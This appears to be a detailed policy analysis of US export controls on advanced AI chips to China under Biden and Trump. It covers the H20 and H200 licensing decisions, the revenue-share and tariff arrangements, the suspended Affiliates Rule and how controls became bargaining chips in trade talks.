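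The strategy says less about chips. One passage says Taiwan gets attention partly because it dominates semiconductor production, but mostly because of its location. Another offers better treatment in trade, technology sharing and arms purchases to countries that do more for their own region's security and "align their export controls with ours". This offer has the same purpose as the plan's item on backfilling, but uses a reward instead of a tariff.

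The strategy has no equivalent to the plan's sentence on denying adversaries computing power. Its closest statement is a general guideline that trade with China should be balanced and "focused on non-sensitive factors", which a reader could reasonably have taken to exclude advanced AI chips. Within a week of the strategy's release, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Either he did not consider the H200 sensitive, or the guideline was never meant to limit what he could approve.

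### The memorandum and the plan compared

| | Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Trump's Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Lead the world in safe, secure and trustworthy AI; use it in defence and intelligence; shape international rules | "Unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" |
| Rival | "Competitors" and "adversaries"; China not named in the public text | China by name, and "adversaries" in the passage on chips |
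| Role of safety | Part of the goal; voluntary tests of frontier models before release | A security precaution; tests of frontier models and research on controlling them, alongside lighter regulation |
| Role of allies | Partners in writing international rules | Customers for American AI who should also copy US export controls |
| Role of exports | No export programme in the public text | Sales of complete AI packages to a US-led alliance |
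| Role of denial | Absent from the public text; BIS pursued it in separate rules | An explicit aim, with steps on enforcement and chipmaking tools |

Trump's officials look keener on denial than Biden's in the last row only because Biden kept his chip rules out of his public strategy. It is fairer to compare the plan's passage on chips with BIS's explanations of its rules under Biden. The two administrations agree there on the reason for denial, the need to stop diversion and the importance of chipmaking tools, so on that evidence the plan continued Biden's approach.

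Naming China also matters less than it seems to. The licence requirement applied to China whether or not the White House mentioned it, and companies knew which adversary Biden meant. "Leadership" and "dominance" differ mostly in tone, since Trump's officials continued to use both.

The substantive change was in exports. Biden's officials restricted dangerous foreign sales and mainly tried to protect the rest from unnecessary damage, while Trump's made sales a security goal in themselves. CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, calls this a markedly different approach, noting that Biden's effort relied heavily on chip controls and ended in a rule on worldwide access that angered allies, while Trump's team promotes American technology abroad. That describes policy towards most of the world well, but it fits the plan's passages on China poorly, because those call for more restriction.

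Biden wanted to negotiate the rules for AI with allies, while the introduction to Trump's plan assumes that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards. On that view, influence comes from sales, and a large customer base matters more than a treaty. If that is right, every country that buys Chinese chips is a loss, even one with no military importance. This assumption also gives American companies a strong argument for fewer restrictions, because they can present their revenue as a measure of national influence.

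Trump's drafters removed safety from Biden's definition of the goal, but some of the practical work continued. Arnold & Porter lists federal support for research into how AI models reach their answers and how to control them. The same Commerce Department unit, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also kept testing frontier models. Dropping the word "safe" would probably have made little difference to a chip exporter under either president, since the export rules had always rested on military and security arguments.

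### Was the plan tougher than the policy that followed?

On 14 July 2025, nine days before the plan came out, Nvidia announced that the administration had agreed to license H20 sales to China again. That decision was at odds with the plan's sentence on denying computing power to adversaries, because it allowed sales to one of them.

In July, officials could still plausibly argue that the H20 was not advanced, because the document did not specify which chips counted as advanced computing power and the H20 falls well below the main threshold. That argument was somewhat inconsistent with the administration's own decision to stop the chip in April, but Biden's officials had not restricted the H20 either.

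The defence does not work for the H200, because BIS moved that chip to case-by-case review in January 2026 even though it is far above the threshold. Taking the plan's sentence literally would have meant keeping the presumption of denial. BIS had also suspended its rule on the affiliates of blacklisted firms in November 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of stronger enforcement. On sales to China, then, the plan seems to have been more hawkish than the following year's policy.

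How much of a reversal this was depends on whether one treats the plan's reasons or its recommendations as the commitment. The plan cites denial as a reason for controls, but it does not recommend keeping the existing limits on chips for China, let alone tightening them. A government could license H200 sales and still carry out every step in the plan's chapter on exports, including tracking chips, pursuing smugglers and controlling sub-systems. Arnold & Porter told its clients to expect wider controls on AI exports. The plan's text supports that expectation for chipmaking tools, but not for chips.

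The phrase about free-riding also leaves room for chip sales. Free riders benefit without paying, so one remedy is to charge them, and Trump's terms for H200 sales gave the US government 25% of the proceeds. Charging does not achieve denial, because a chip works equally well for the buyer whatever the price. There is no sign that the drafters chose the phrase with this in mind, but it fits the later policy better than their sentence on denial does.

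The plan may also have been a compromise. As a senator, Rubio had pressed for tougher technology controls on China, while Sacks had argued publicly for selling American chips widely. A document both could sign would probably use strong language on both adversaries and exports, and avoid naming the chips they might disagree about. If the plan was a compromise, it is weak evidence of what Trump would decide about any particular sale.

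Policy had been softer than the Action Plan, but in November 2026 BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips, a step the plan had not called for. For Chinese companies that had been renting computing power abroad, the rule was tougher than anything in the plan.

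## Which controls on China were kept, tightened or suspended?

Most of the Biden administration's controls on China were still in force at the end of October 2026. The Trump administration added several more in 2025, then gave up two of the broadest during trade talks with Beijing. The table covers January 2025 to October 2026. It leaves out sales of the H20 and H200, where officials tightened the policy and then loosened it.

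| Control | In January 2025 | What Trump's officials did | Result by end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence requirement for 3A090 chips | Applied to all of China | Left it in place | Kept |
| Licensing policy for Blackwell-class chips | Presumption of denial | Left it in place | Kept |
| High-bandwidth memory | Licence required since December 2024 | Left it in place | Kept |
| Chipmaking tools | Licence required for advanced Chinese factories | Left the main controls in place | Kept |
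| Huawei's Ascend AI chips | No specific warning to users | Warned in May 2025 that users risk penalties | Tightened |
| Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants in China | Standing permission to receive American tools | Withdrew the permissions and issued annual licences | Tightened |
| Entity List | Included 140 organisations added in December 2024 | Added more Chinese organisations | Tightened |
| Chip-design software | Licence required for some tools and customers | Extended the requirement to all of China in May 2025; withdrew it in July | Reversed |
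| Affiliates of listed companies | Exempt unless BIS listed them by name | Covered them in September 2025; suspended the rule in November | Suspended |

### What stayed in place

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July 2025 that the highest-end chips should stay under export control and out of China, but that the United States need not cut China off from everything. The Wire China, which reported the remark, found the Action Plan's approach to export controls similar on paper to Biden's.

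The following month Trump suggested that he might let Nvidia sell China a Blackwell chip with its performance cut by 30% to 50%. Saif Khan, who had helped design Biden's controls, told The Wire China that unlimited sales of such a chip would amount to cancelling the policy, because Chinese companies could make up the difference by buying more of them. BIS did not go that far, and its January 2026 rule kept full-strength Blackwell chips under the presumption of denial because they exceed the rule's ceilings on TPP and memory speed.

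However, those numerical ceilings do not exclude Blackwell chips by name. Halving the performance of a B200 would bring its TPP down to about 18,000, below the ceiling of 21,000. If Nvidia also slowed the memory enough and met the rule's other conditions, the chip would qualify for case-by-case review without BIS changing the regulations.

There is less evidence on memory and chipmaking tools, because BIS does not publish its licensing decisions, but the rules themselves stayed in place. BIS's November 2026 rule on data centres exempted high-bandwidth memory by citing paragraph 3A090.c, which would have been unnecessary if that paragraph were no longer in force. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, even as it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

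### Huawei's chips, foreign-owned plants and the Entity List

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on the chips that Chinese companies buy when they cannot get Nvidia's. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three Huawei processors, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS warned that anyone using them without its authorisation risked fines, loss of export privileges or prison.

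General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item they know is connected with a violation of the export rules. BIS reasoned that the foreign direct product rule probably covers any Chinese processor powerful enough to meet the description in 3A090. The designer would then have needed a licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory would have needed another to send the chips back. BIS concluded that, without those licences, the chip was probably the product of a violation.

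BIS told buyers to check with their suppliers that the licences existed. It exempted people who obtain a chip only to analyse it, for example by taking it apart. Publishing the list also made the prohibition easier to enforce, since a company that had read it could hardly claim ignorance.

The threat is weak inside China, where BIS has little power over a data centre that already does without American supplies. It should be more effective against a Malaysian or Gulf company that depends on Nvidia chips. The guidance therefore probably limits Huawei's exports more than its sales at home, which fits the market-share argument at least as well as the denial argument.

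China's government called US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips "unilateral bullying", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Urges BIS to Rescind Guidance Outlining Restrictions on Huawei Ascend Chips* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept the guidance but softened its announcement, which had first said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. The later version, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), said only that the bureau was "alerting industry to the risks".

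At the end of August 2025 BIS tightened controls on foreign-owned chip plants in China. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there, and TSMC makes processors in Nanjing. All three had validated end-user status, which let them receive American tools without applying for a licence each time. BIS withdrew that status, effective at the end of the year, and complained that no American-owned plant had the same privilege. It intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology.

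The US government approved annual licences for Samsung and SK Hynix for 2026, and TSMC announced one for Nanjing at the start of January. The plants could carry on much as before, but their owners now had to reapply every year. This tightened the controls, although the main targets were South Korean and Taiwanese companies. It also gave American officials a yearly chance to ask those companies, or their governments, for something in return.

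BIS also kept adding to the Entity List. In March 2025 it listed more than 50 Chinese organisations, including the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, and subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. Later that year it added Shanghai Suochen, a public company that makes engineering software, for supplying what officials called "key customers in the Chinese military-industrial complex". Kharon, which sells customer-screening data, then found that several subsidiaries two levels below Suochen had also done business with military organisations for years. BIS had not listed these subsidiaries by name. The Affiliates Rule, which it issued that September, was meant to cover such companies.

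### Forty days of controls on design software

In late May 2025, BIS wrote to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the three leading suppliers of the electronic design automation software that engineers use to design chips and check them before manufacture. The letter to Cadence required a licence for a broad class of this software whenever any party to the transaction was in China, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025). BIS cited an unacceptable risk that the Chinese military would end up using the software.

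Letters of this kind usually name particular customers, but BIS treated all of China as the risk. Kirkland & Ellis considered this a new use of the tool, following a similar letter to Nvidia about the H20 in April. Chinese companies could keep using software they had already installed, but the suppliers could not send them updates or patches. The firm's lawyers also predicted that the administration might withdraw the letters if relations with China improved.

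In April, China had restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. China refines most of the world's supply. Relations improved in June, when Trump and President Xi Jinping spoke by telephone and their negotiators met in London. Caixin Global (2025) reports that on 27 June China's Commerce Ministry published the outline of a deal under which China would review and approve applications for controlled exports and the United States would cancel restrictions of its own. On 2 July, Synopsys (2025) announced that BIS had rescinded its letter with immediate effect, and the restriction on Cadence ended after forty days.

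Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reports that BIS withdrew another letter on the same day. The letter had gone to Enterprise Products, an American pipeline company, and restricted exports of ethane, a gas that Chinese factories turn into plastic. Ethane has little to do with advanced weapons, so restricting it suggests that officials were looking for goods whose loss would hurt China.

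Trivium China (2025), a consultancy, had concluded that the software ban looked more like a negotiating tactic than a lasting policy. The timing supports that reading. BIS had found an unacceptable military risk in May. By July, the prospects for rare-earth supplies had changed, with no obvious change in the Chinese military.

### The rise and suspension of the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule is a harder case because it dealt with a long-standing problem. Until 29 September 2025, Entity List restrictions applied to the organisations BIS had named, but usually not to their legally separate subsidiaries. A listed company could create a new firm and buy through it until BIS found out and listed that firm too.

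The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) replaced the previous approach with an ownership test. If listed organisations owned at least 50% of a foreign company, directly or indirectly, the same restrictions automatically applied to that company. The rule combined their stakes, so a firm owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would also be restricted.

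The restriction also passed down a chain of ownership. If a listed company owned half of company B, and B owned half of company C, B's restriction extended to C, even though the listed company's indirect stake in C was only 25%.

Exporters had to find out who owned their customers, and BIS could penalise them even for mistakes made in good faith. An exporter unsure of a customer's ownership had to resolve the doubt, apply for a licence or find an exemption. BIS argued that this should be manageable because the Treasury Department already used a 50% test for financial sanctions. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

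WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese companies, estimated that the rule extended restrictions on about 1,300 listed parties connected with China to more than 20,000 of their subsidiaries and other affiliates. WireScreen has a commercial interest in a high figure, but even half that number would have been a very large expansion.

Few of the affected companies would have lost access to advanced AI chips, because every company in China and every Chinese company's subsidiary abroad already needed a licence for those. The rule mattered for less advanced chips, machine parts and ordinary software that an unlisted Chinese firm could otherwise buy freely. For chipmakers, these could include the parts needed to keep a production line running.

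The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that national security and foreign policy interests required its rule extending the Entity List to affiliates of listed entities "or a stricter rule". In the agency's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said BIS was "closing the loopholes".

Ten days later, on 9 October, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. They would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers some goods made abroad with American technology. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in a television interview that day. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted that the announcement had not come from BIS, which had issued the rule.

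The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its expansion of end-user controls for affiliates on 10 November 2025, after the rule had been in force for six weeks. Some transactions were never subject to it because BIS had temporarily exempted them until late November. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the restrictions for a year and provided for them to return automatically on 10 November 2026. Officials also promised to keep evaluating the security interests involved.

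BIS expected the suspension to save companies only 245 licence applications over the year. That is far fewer than WireScreen's 20,000 affiliates, so BIS presumably expected most exporters to drop restricted customers or never to deal with them. Applications to export to listed companies usually face a presumption of denial, so many exporters would have had little reason to apply.

The restrictions did not return on schedule. On 23 September 2026 Bessent announced that the two governments would extend their trade truce from 10 November to 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as saying negotiators wanted to see whether they could do "a bigger deal". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on 9 November, then extended the suspension to 10 January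 as well. It gave no findings from the bureau's year of evaluation and no security reason for the delay.

China made matching moves that day. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported the extension for rare-earth controls. China also extended its suspension of a ban on sending goods with military uses to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Chinese exporters still need a licence to supply those 16, so China kept more control during its suspension than BIS, which lifted the licence requirement for affiliates. That requirement will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again.

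### Did controls become negotiable?

The United States eased some controls as part of trade deals with China. It withdrew the software letters in July 2025 under a deal over rare earths, and suspended the Affiliates Rule in November under a larger one. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists that suspension among the American concessions, alongside a cut of ten percentage points in tariffs on Chinese goods and a pause in measures against Chinese shipping.

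In return, China agreed to suspend its October controls, issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals, and end investigations of American chip companies. It also promised to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports that by the time the truce came up for renewal, the two governments were discussing coal sales, flights and tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods. A rule that BIS had described as necessary for security was now tied to the progress of those talks.

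Biden's officials had rejected this kind of exchange. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told her Chinese hosts in August 2023 that the United States would not negotiate over national security. Jake Sullivan restated the position after leaving office, telling The Wire China that controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools "should not be up for negotiation".

Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, told The Wire China that bargaining over export controls might make it harder to win allies' cooperation. China had long accused the United States of using the controls for economic leverage. American officials had always denied it, and they relied on that denial when they asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of their own. After watching BIS trade a control for rare earths, Dutch officials have less reason to accept that the next request is about security.

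Biden officials were more willing to bargain over export controls than their language suggested. They exempted Japan and the Netherlands from some of their rules to win cooperation. But those exemptions were meant to make the restrictions on China work better, whereas the Trump administration was bargaining with China over the restrictions themselves.

Trump's officials have defended their approach mainly by pointing to what they obtained. The White House called the November 2025 deal a "massive victory" that safeguarded economic strength and national security. In July 2025, Bessent had described the halt on H20 sales as a negotiating chip the United States had used in talks with China.

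This can reasonably be defended on security grounds, because American arms manufacturers need rare-earth magnets, and a prolonged Chinese embargo could do more immediate harm to the military than sales of design software or machine parts. Congress did not rank the objectives of export controls, so officials can accept one risk to reduce another. But that requires comparing the risks, and BIS published no comparison when it suspended the Affiliates Rule or when it extended the suspension.

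Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Action Plan who left the administration in August 2025, offered a different defence. He told The Wire China that the aim of keeping AI from the Chinese military was "a nice lie" and that the controls were really about economic competition. He argued that the military would get what it needed whether or not China could buy the H20. If Ball is right, trading a control for an economic concession is ordinary commercial policy. But his argument undercuts the reasons BIS has given for its chip rules under both presidents, and no serving official has openly adopted it.

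Through 2025, Trump's officials traded away only controls they had imposed themselves that year. The administration could therefore claim that it had given up none of the controls it inherited. An unnamed official similarly pointed out to The Wire China that even after the H20 reversal, Nvidia needed a licence that Biden had never required. In July 2025, Trivium China doubted that Biden-era controls were negotiable, but added that if any president would trade them away, it would be Trump.

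Some of Trump's own measures also survived Chinese objections. BIS softened its announcement of the Huawei guidance but kept the guidance itself, and it did not restore the plants' standing permissions. The Affiliates Rule's docket number begins with the date 9 May 2025, which suggests that officials were preparing the rule more than four months before they issued it. They probably wanted it for its own sake, rather than for the talks, and then found that it was useful in bargaining with China.

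China answered the Affiliates Rule with far heavier restrictions of its own, and the United States suspended the rule within weeks, leaving exporters unsure which restrictions will last. Officials could reasonably conclude, in China, that retaliation works and, in the United States, that a new control is useful even if they mean to give it up.

### Who was left to write the rules?

Kevin Wolf, a lawyer at Akin Gump who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, sees a more basic problem than bargaining. Companies invest billions on the assumption that the government is coherent, even if slow, and he argued in Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* that this coherence had broken down. He blamed the loss of the government's experts on AI, chips and chipmaking tools, who he said "were all fired or quit early last year". He also said that the speeches and consultations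 that normally accompany new rules had stopped, and that he had no idea what the administration's aim was.

In 2025 The Wire China, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, reported that BIS had lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licence applications, through resignations and cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency. In April Trump fired David Feith, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council (NSC), after meeting the activist Laura Loomer. The White House later closed Feith's directorate, which had been central to designing Biden's controls. In July the State Department shut the office that helped coordinate its work on chips and AI.

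These losses changed how officials made decisions. During the 2023 revision, Raimondo's department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House overruled it. A former State Department official told The Wire China that by 2025 a few people in the White House and the Commerce Department, notably Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, were making most of the decisions on AI. BIS staff did not help draft the controls on design software, which may help explain why the letters were so broad and so easy to withdraw.

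The loss of staff did not always favour China, because it also slowed licence approvals drastically and left tens of thousands of applications waiting. While a supplier's application is pending, its Chinese customer goes without the goods, as if BIS had refused the licence. The State Department defended its reorganisation as a way to speed up decisions without losing important skills.

Wolf was speaking mostly about the worldwide chip rules, where the administration had cancelled one system without replacing it. His criticism fits the China controls less well, because companies could see that the main restrictions on chips and tools remained in place, even if they could not predict what would happen to newer ones. Much of the criticism in both articles also comes from people who had worked on earlier policy, and who may notice the departure of their colleagues more than any gain in speed.

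The law firm Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend of BIS progressively expanding its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The steps on Huawei, the foreign-owned plants and the Entity List fit that trend, as does the rule on remote access that BIS issued in November 2026.

Most of the trend, though, dates from Biden's term. Between January 2025 and October 2026, BIS tightened several secondary controls, suspended the broadest one it had introduced, and relaxed its policy on the H200, the most powerful AI chip it has agreed to consider for China. Before November 2026, it would have been hard to see a clear direction in the changes made since Trump took office.

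Even a trend towards tighter control would not refute Wolf, since a government can add restrictions for years without a settled purpose. The announcement of the November 2026 rule gives some support to his complaint about the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS said the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the NSC, an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. This suggests that the NSC had recovered some ability to make chip policy. It also means that the Treasury, which was negotiating the trade truce with China under Bessent, had helped write the strictest new chip control of Trump's second term.

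## How did H20 and H200 sales to China come to be allowed?

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 in China. Nine months later it agreed to consider applications for the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). The administration changed its position in five steps but published a rule only for the last, so most of what outsiders know about the other four comes from company filings and the president's remarks.

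### The H20, from a ban to a 15% share

The US government told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, it was unclear how many licences officials would grant, if any. Nvidia later lowered the charge from $5.5 billion to $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials.

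BIS imposed the requirement by letter and did not change the thresholds in 3A090. According to Nvidia's filing, the government's reason was the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer. BIS had restricted supplies to large Chinese supercomputers since 2022, even when each chip was below the thresholds. A group quoted by Fidelity argued that Tencent had very likely broken those restrictions already by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model. If the group was right, a chip's low TPP was a poor guide to what a buyer could do with thousands of chips.

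In July, as Becher describes, the administration quietly assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. AMD received a similar assurance for its China chip, the MI308. BIS could keep the licence requirement in place and start approving applications. Officials defended the change partly on grounds of market share.

Trump told reporters on 11 August that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China. He said he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had persuaded him to accept less. In its quarterly filing later that month, Nvidia stated that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

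The arrangement was worth little in practice. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia at the end of July to ask whether the H20 contained a back door, and then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and 15% of that is about $7.5 million.

### Could the government charge for a licence?

Lawyers and members of Congress questioned the 15% share as soon as Trump confirmed it. Their main objections were based on the export control statute and the Constitution.

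The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could argue that a share of later revenue is not a charge for handling an application. But that reading would leave the prohibition with little effect, because officials could process an application for free and then charge any amount for approving it.

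The Constitution bars any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has enforced this strictly. In 1998 it struck down a federal harbour tax as it applied to exports, because the tax was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect the cost of the exporter's use of the port. Charging a percentage of chip revenue has the same problem, since the amount depends on the value of the sale.

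The government's best answer was probably to argue that the clause did not apply, because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and Nvidia could send them to China without their entering an American state. The government could also argue that the companies had agreed to pay. Nvidia and AMD were best placed to challenge either argument in court, but doing so would have put at risk the licences they had just been promised.

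### Trump's offer of the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump wrote on his social media platform that he had told President Xi Jinping the United States would let Nvidia ship the H200 to approved customers in China. He excluded Blackwell and the coming Rubin generation. He also wrote that "$25% [sic] will be paid to the United States of America", according to ArcaMax. He did not say what the 25% would be a percentage of, or which law would allow the government to collect it.

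Some Republicans objected. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored a bill on chip export licences, and fifteen other Republicans joined him. ArcaMax reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill and endorsed a post claiming that it would weaken the president's position with China. The disagreement later led Mast, as chairman, to publish the licensing records.

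The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned Trump's announcement into a rule five weeks later. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) presents the rule as following from Trump's decision. The agency's head, Jeffrey Kessler, made a market-share argument, saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

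### What the January rule requires

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. It sets limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below them. The MI325X is just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second by AMD's published figures. BIS seems to have chosen two products it was willing to license and then set the limits to fit them. It published no estimate of how much computing power China could safely have.

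Besides meeting the ceilings, the exporter must certify several things about supply, customers and testing. BIS applies the presumption of denial to any application that includes neither those certifications nor a promise to supply them before export.

The supply certifications are meant to put American buyers first. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also show that production for China will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

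Taken literally, the condition on factories is very hard to meet. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell chips on closely related production lines, so while demand exceeds supply, a new H200 for China may take the place of a Blackwell chip for an American data centre. An exporter could meet the condition more easily by selling chips it already had in stock. BIS promised to check the certificates routinely, but it did not explain how it would judge what a factory would otherwise have made.

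### How the 50% cap works

The rule also caps total exports of each chip model to China and Macau at half of what customers in the United States have received for domestic use. BIS counts both totals in TPP, from the model's US launch to the date of the application.

Suppose American customers have received 1,000,000 H200s since the launch. At a TPP of about 15,800 each, their total TPP is about 15.8 billion. The cap for China is half of that, about 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s. If Nvidia has already exported 300,000 to China, it may apply to send another 200,000. After that, it must sell two more H200s in the United States for each additional one it sends to China.

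For a single model, counting TPP gives the same result as counting chips. More importantly, BIS compares each model only with itself. American purchases of Blackwell chips don't raise the H200's cap, so the cap stops growing once American customers stop buying H200s. It never shrinks, because the count is cumulative.

The cap also makes it hard for Nvidia to sell China another chip designed only for that market, as it did with the H20. Such a chip would have no American sales, and because the cap limits exports to half of those sales, Nvidia could not export any. Nvidia would likewise have to find American customers for a slowed-down Blackwell chip before it could export any under this policy. The rule's summary also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, although the amended regulation does not repeat that condition.

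### Customer checks and laboratory tests

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and that no military user or blacklisted company will have remote access to them. The Chinese buyer must describe how it screens its customers and protects the building where the chips will be kept. If the buyer plans to rent out computing time, the exporter must give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

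Some of the conditions apply to models trained on the chips. If the buyer provides cloud services, it may not transfer the weights of those models to anyone the licence application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and regularly publishes the weights of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would stop it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. BIS would know if a company published a model's weights, but it would struggle to prove which chips had trained the model, or to detect a private transfer between two Chinese companies.

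The testing condition is easier to enforce. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips. It may test a sample from each batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there and have no financial stake in the sale. Testing prevents an exporter from labelling a more powerful chip as an H200, but it doesn't show how the buyer uses the chip.

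### What stayed under a presumption of denial

BIS kept the presumption of denial for the more powerful chips, for reexports, and for shipments that start abroad. An H200 sent directly from Taiwan to Shanghai is therefore still subject to that presumption, while an identical chip that passes through the United States can receive case-by-case review.

The change applied only to exports to China and Macau. It did not cover other members of Country Group D:5, such as Russia and Iran, or Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Tencent could apply for H200s for a site in Shenzhen with some prospect of success, but its application for a site in Malaysia would still face a presumption of denial. This is odd if the purpose is to keep computing power from China's military, since American officials can inspect a building in Malaysia more easily than one in Shenzhen. It makes more sense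 if officials wanted to limit the policy to sales they could count and tax.

### How a tariff replaced the fee

The government collects its 25% through a tariff, as the BIS rule itself contains no fee. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026) imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips from 15 January, the day the BIS rule took effect. It exempted chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups and public agencies, along with most consumer and industrial uses. The duty therefore falls mainly on chips that enter the country and are then re-exported. The law firm White & Case describes these as imports "not intended for use in the United States" in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.

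None of the tariff order's eleven clauses mentions China or exports, but the tariff's connection to the chip sales was public. *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (Clifford, 2026) pointed Bloomberg's readers to a headline that called the tariff "part of Nvidia Deal".

The two measures work together. TSMC makes H200s in Taiwan. Nvidia brings them to the United States, because the BIS rule requires testing there, and pays a 25% tariff on their declared value at the border. A laboratory tests a sample from each batch, and Nvidia then exports the chips to China under its licence.

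Importers can normally reclaim most of the duty on goods they re-export. This refund, called drawback, would have returned nearly all the money to Nvidia, but Trump ruled it out for this tariff. An importer might also have avoided the duty by using a foreign trade zone, a site in the US where goods incur no duty until they enter the domestic market. But BIS requires the laboratory to test the chips in US "customs territory", which generally excludes such zones for tariff purposes, so the requirement appears to rule this out too.

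The tariff appears to avoid both objections to the 15% share. The government charges for importing a chip, so it can argue that it is neither taxing an export nor selling a licence. The Constitution permits taxes on imports, and section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

However, the tariff is also legally vulnerable. A company can get case-by-case review only if its chips pass through the United States, so it cannot get a licence without paying the tariff. A court that considered the tariff and the licensing rule together might conclude that they amount to an export duty collected at import.

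The security finding is also a poor fit. Trump relied on a Commerce Department investigation that found the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs and depends too heavily on foreign supply. Chips bound for China do not add to that dependence, and the imports behind it are largely exempt. Courts have usually deferred to presidents on section 232, so a challenge would be difficult even if Nvidia or AMD wanted to bring one.

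### What the United States approved

For months, outsiders had only press reports as sources. Reuters reported in May 2026 that the government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but that Nvidia had delivered nothing. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that more buyers had gained formal access but deliveries remained negligible.

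Much better evidence came on 19 November 2026, when Mast released licensing records using his authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026.

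BIS therefore approved about a quarter of what companies requested. It did not necessarily refuse the rest, because some applications may have been pending, and several suppliers may have applied to fill the same order. The approved volume was still large. If all 879,000 approved chips were H200s, their combined TPP would equal that of about 386,000 B200s. Exporters could ship them all under the 50% cap only if American customers had received nearly 1.8 million chips of the same models.

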